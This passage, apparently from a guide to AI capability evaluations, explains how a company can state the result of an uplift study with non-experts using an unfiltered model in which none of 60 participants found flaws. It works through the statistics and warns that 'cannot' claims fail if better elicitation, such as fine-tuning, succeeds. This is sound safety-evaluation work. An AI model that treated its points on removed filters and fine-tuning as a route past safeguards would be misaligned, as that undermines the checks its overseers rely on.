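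The company then gives the best setup to 60 new participants, and none of them finds 12 flaws. If 5% of such people could do it with this setup, the chance of seeing no successes among 60 would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The company can now write:

"We started from the weights of version 3.2, without filters, and gave the model a web browser and a tool that runs code. Four engineers spent six weeks varying the prompts, decoding rule and agent software, and fine-tuning the model on up to 500 examples. With the best setup they found, none of 60 technical non-experts found the flaw in 12 of our 40 test programs within five days. This is good evidence that fewer than 5% of such people would succeed with that setup."

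The company has not ruled out a better setup, so it should not yet write that non-experts "cannot" do this with version 3.2. If an outsider fine-tunes the model on 200 examples and a tenth of non-experts then succeed, the "cannot" claim is false, because 200 examples are within the budget. If that result takes 5,000 examples, the claim may still be true, but it gives no assurance about anyone who has 5,000 examples and a copy of the weights.
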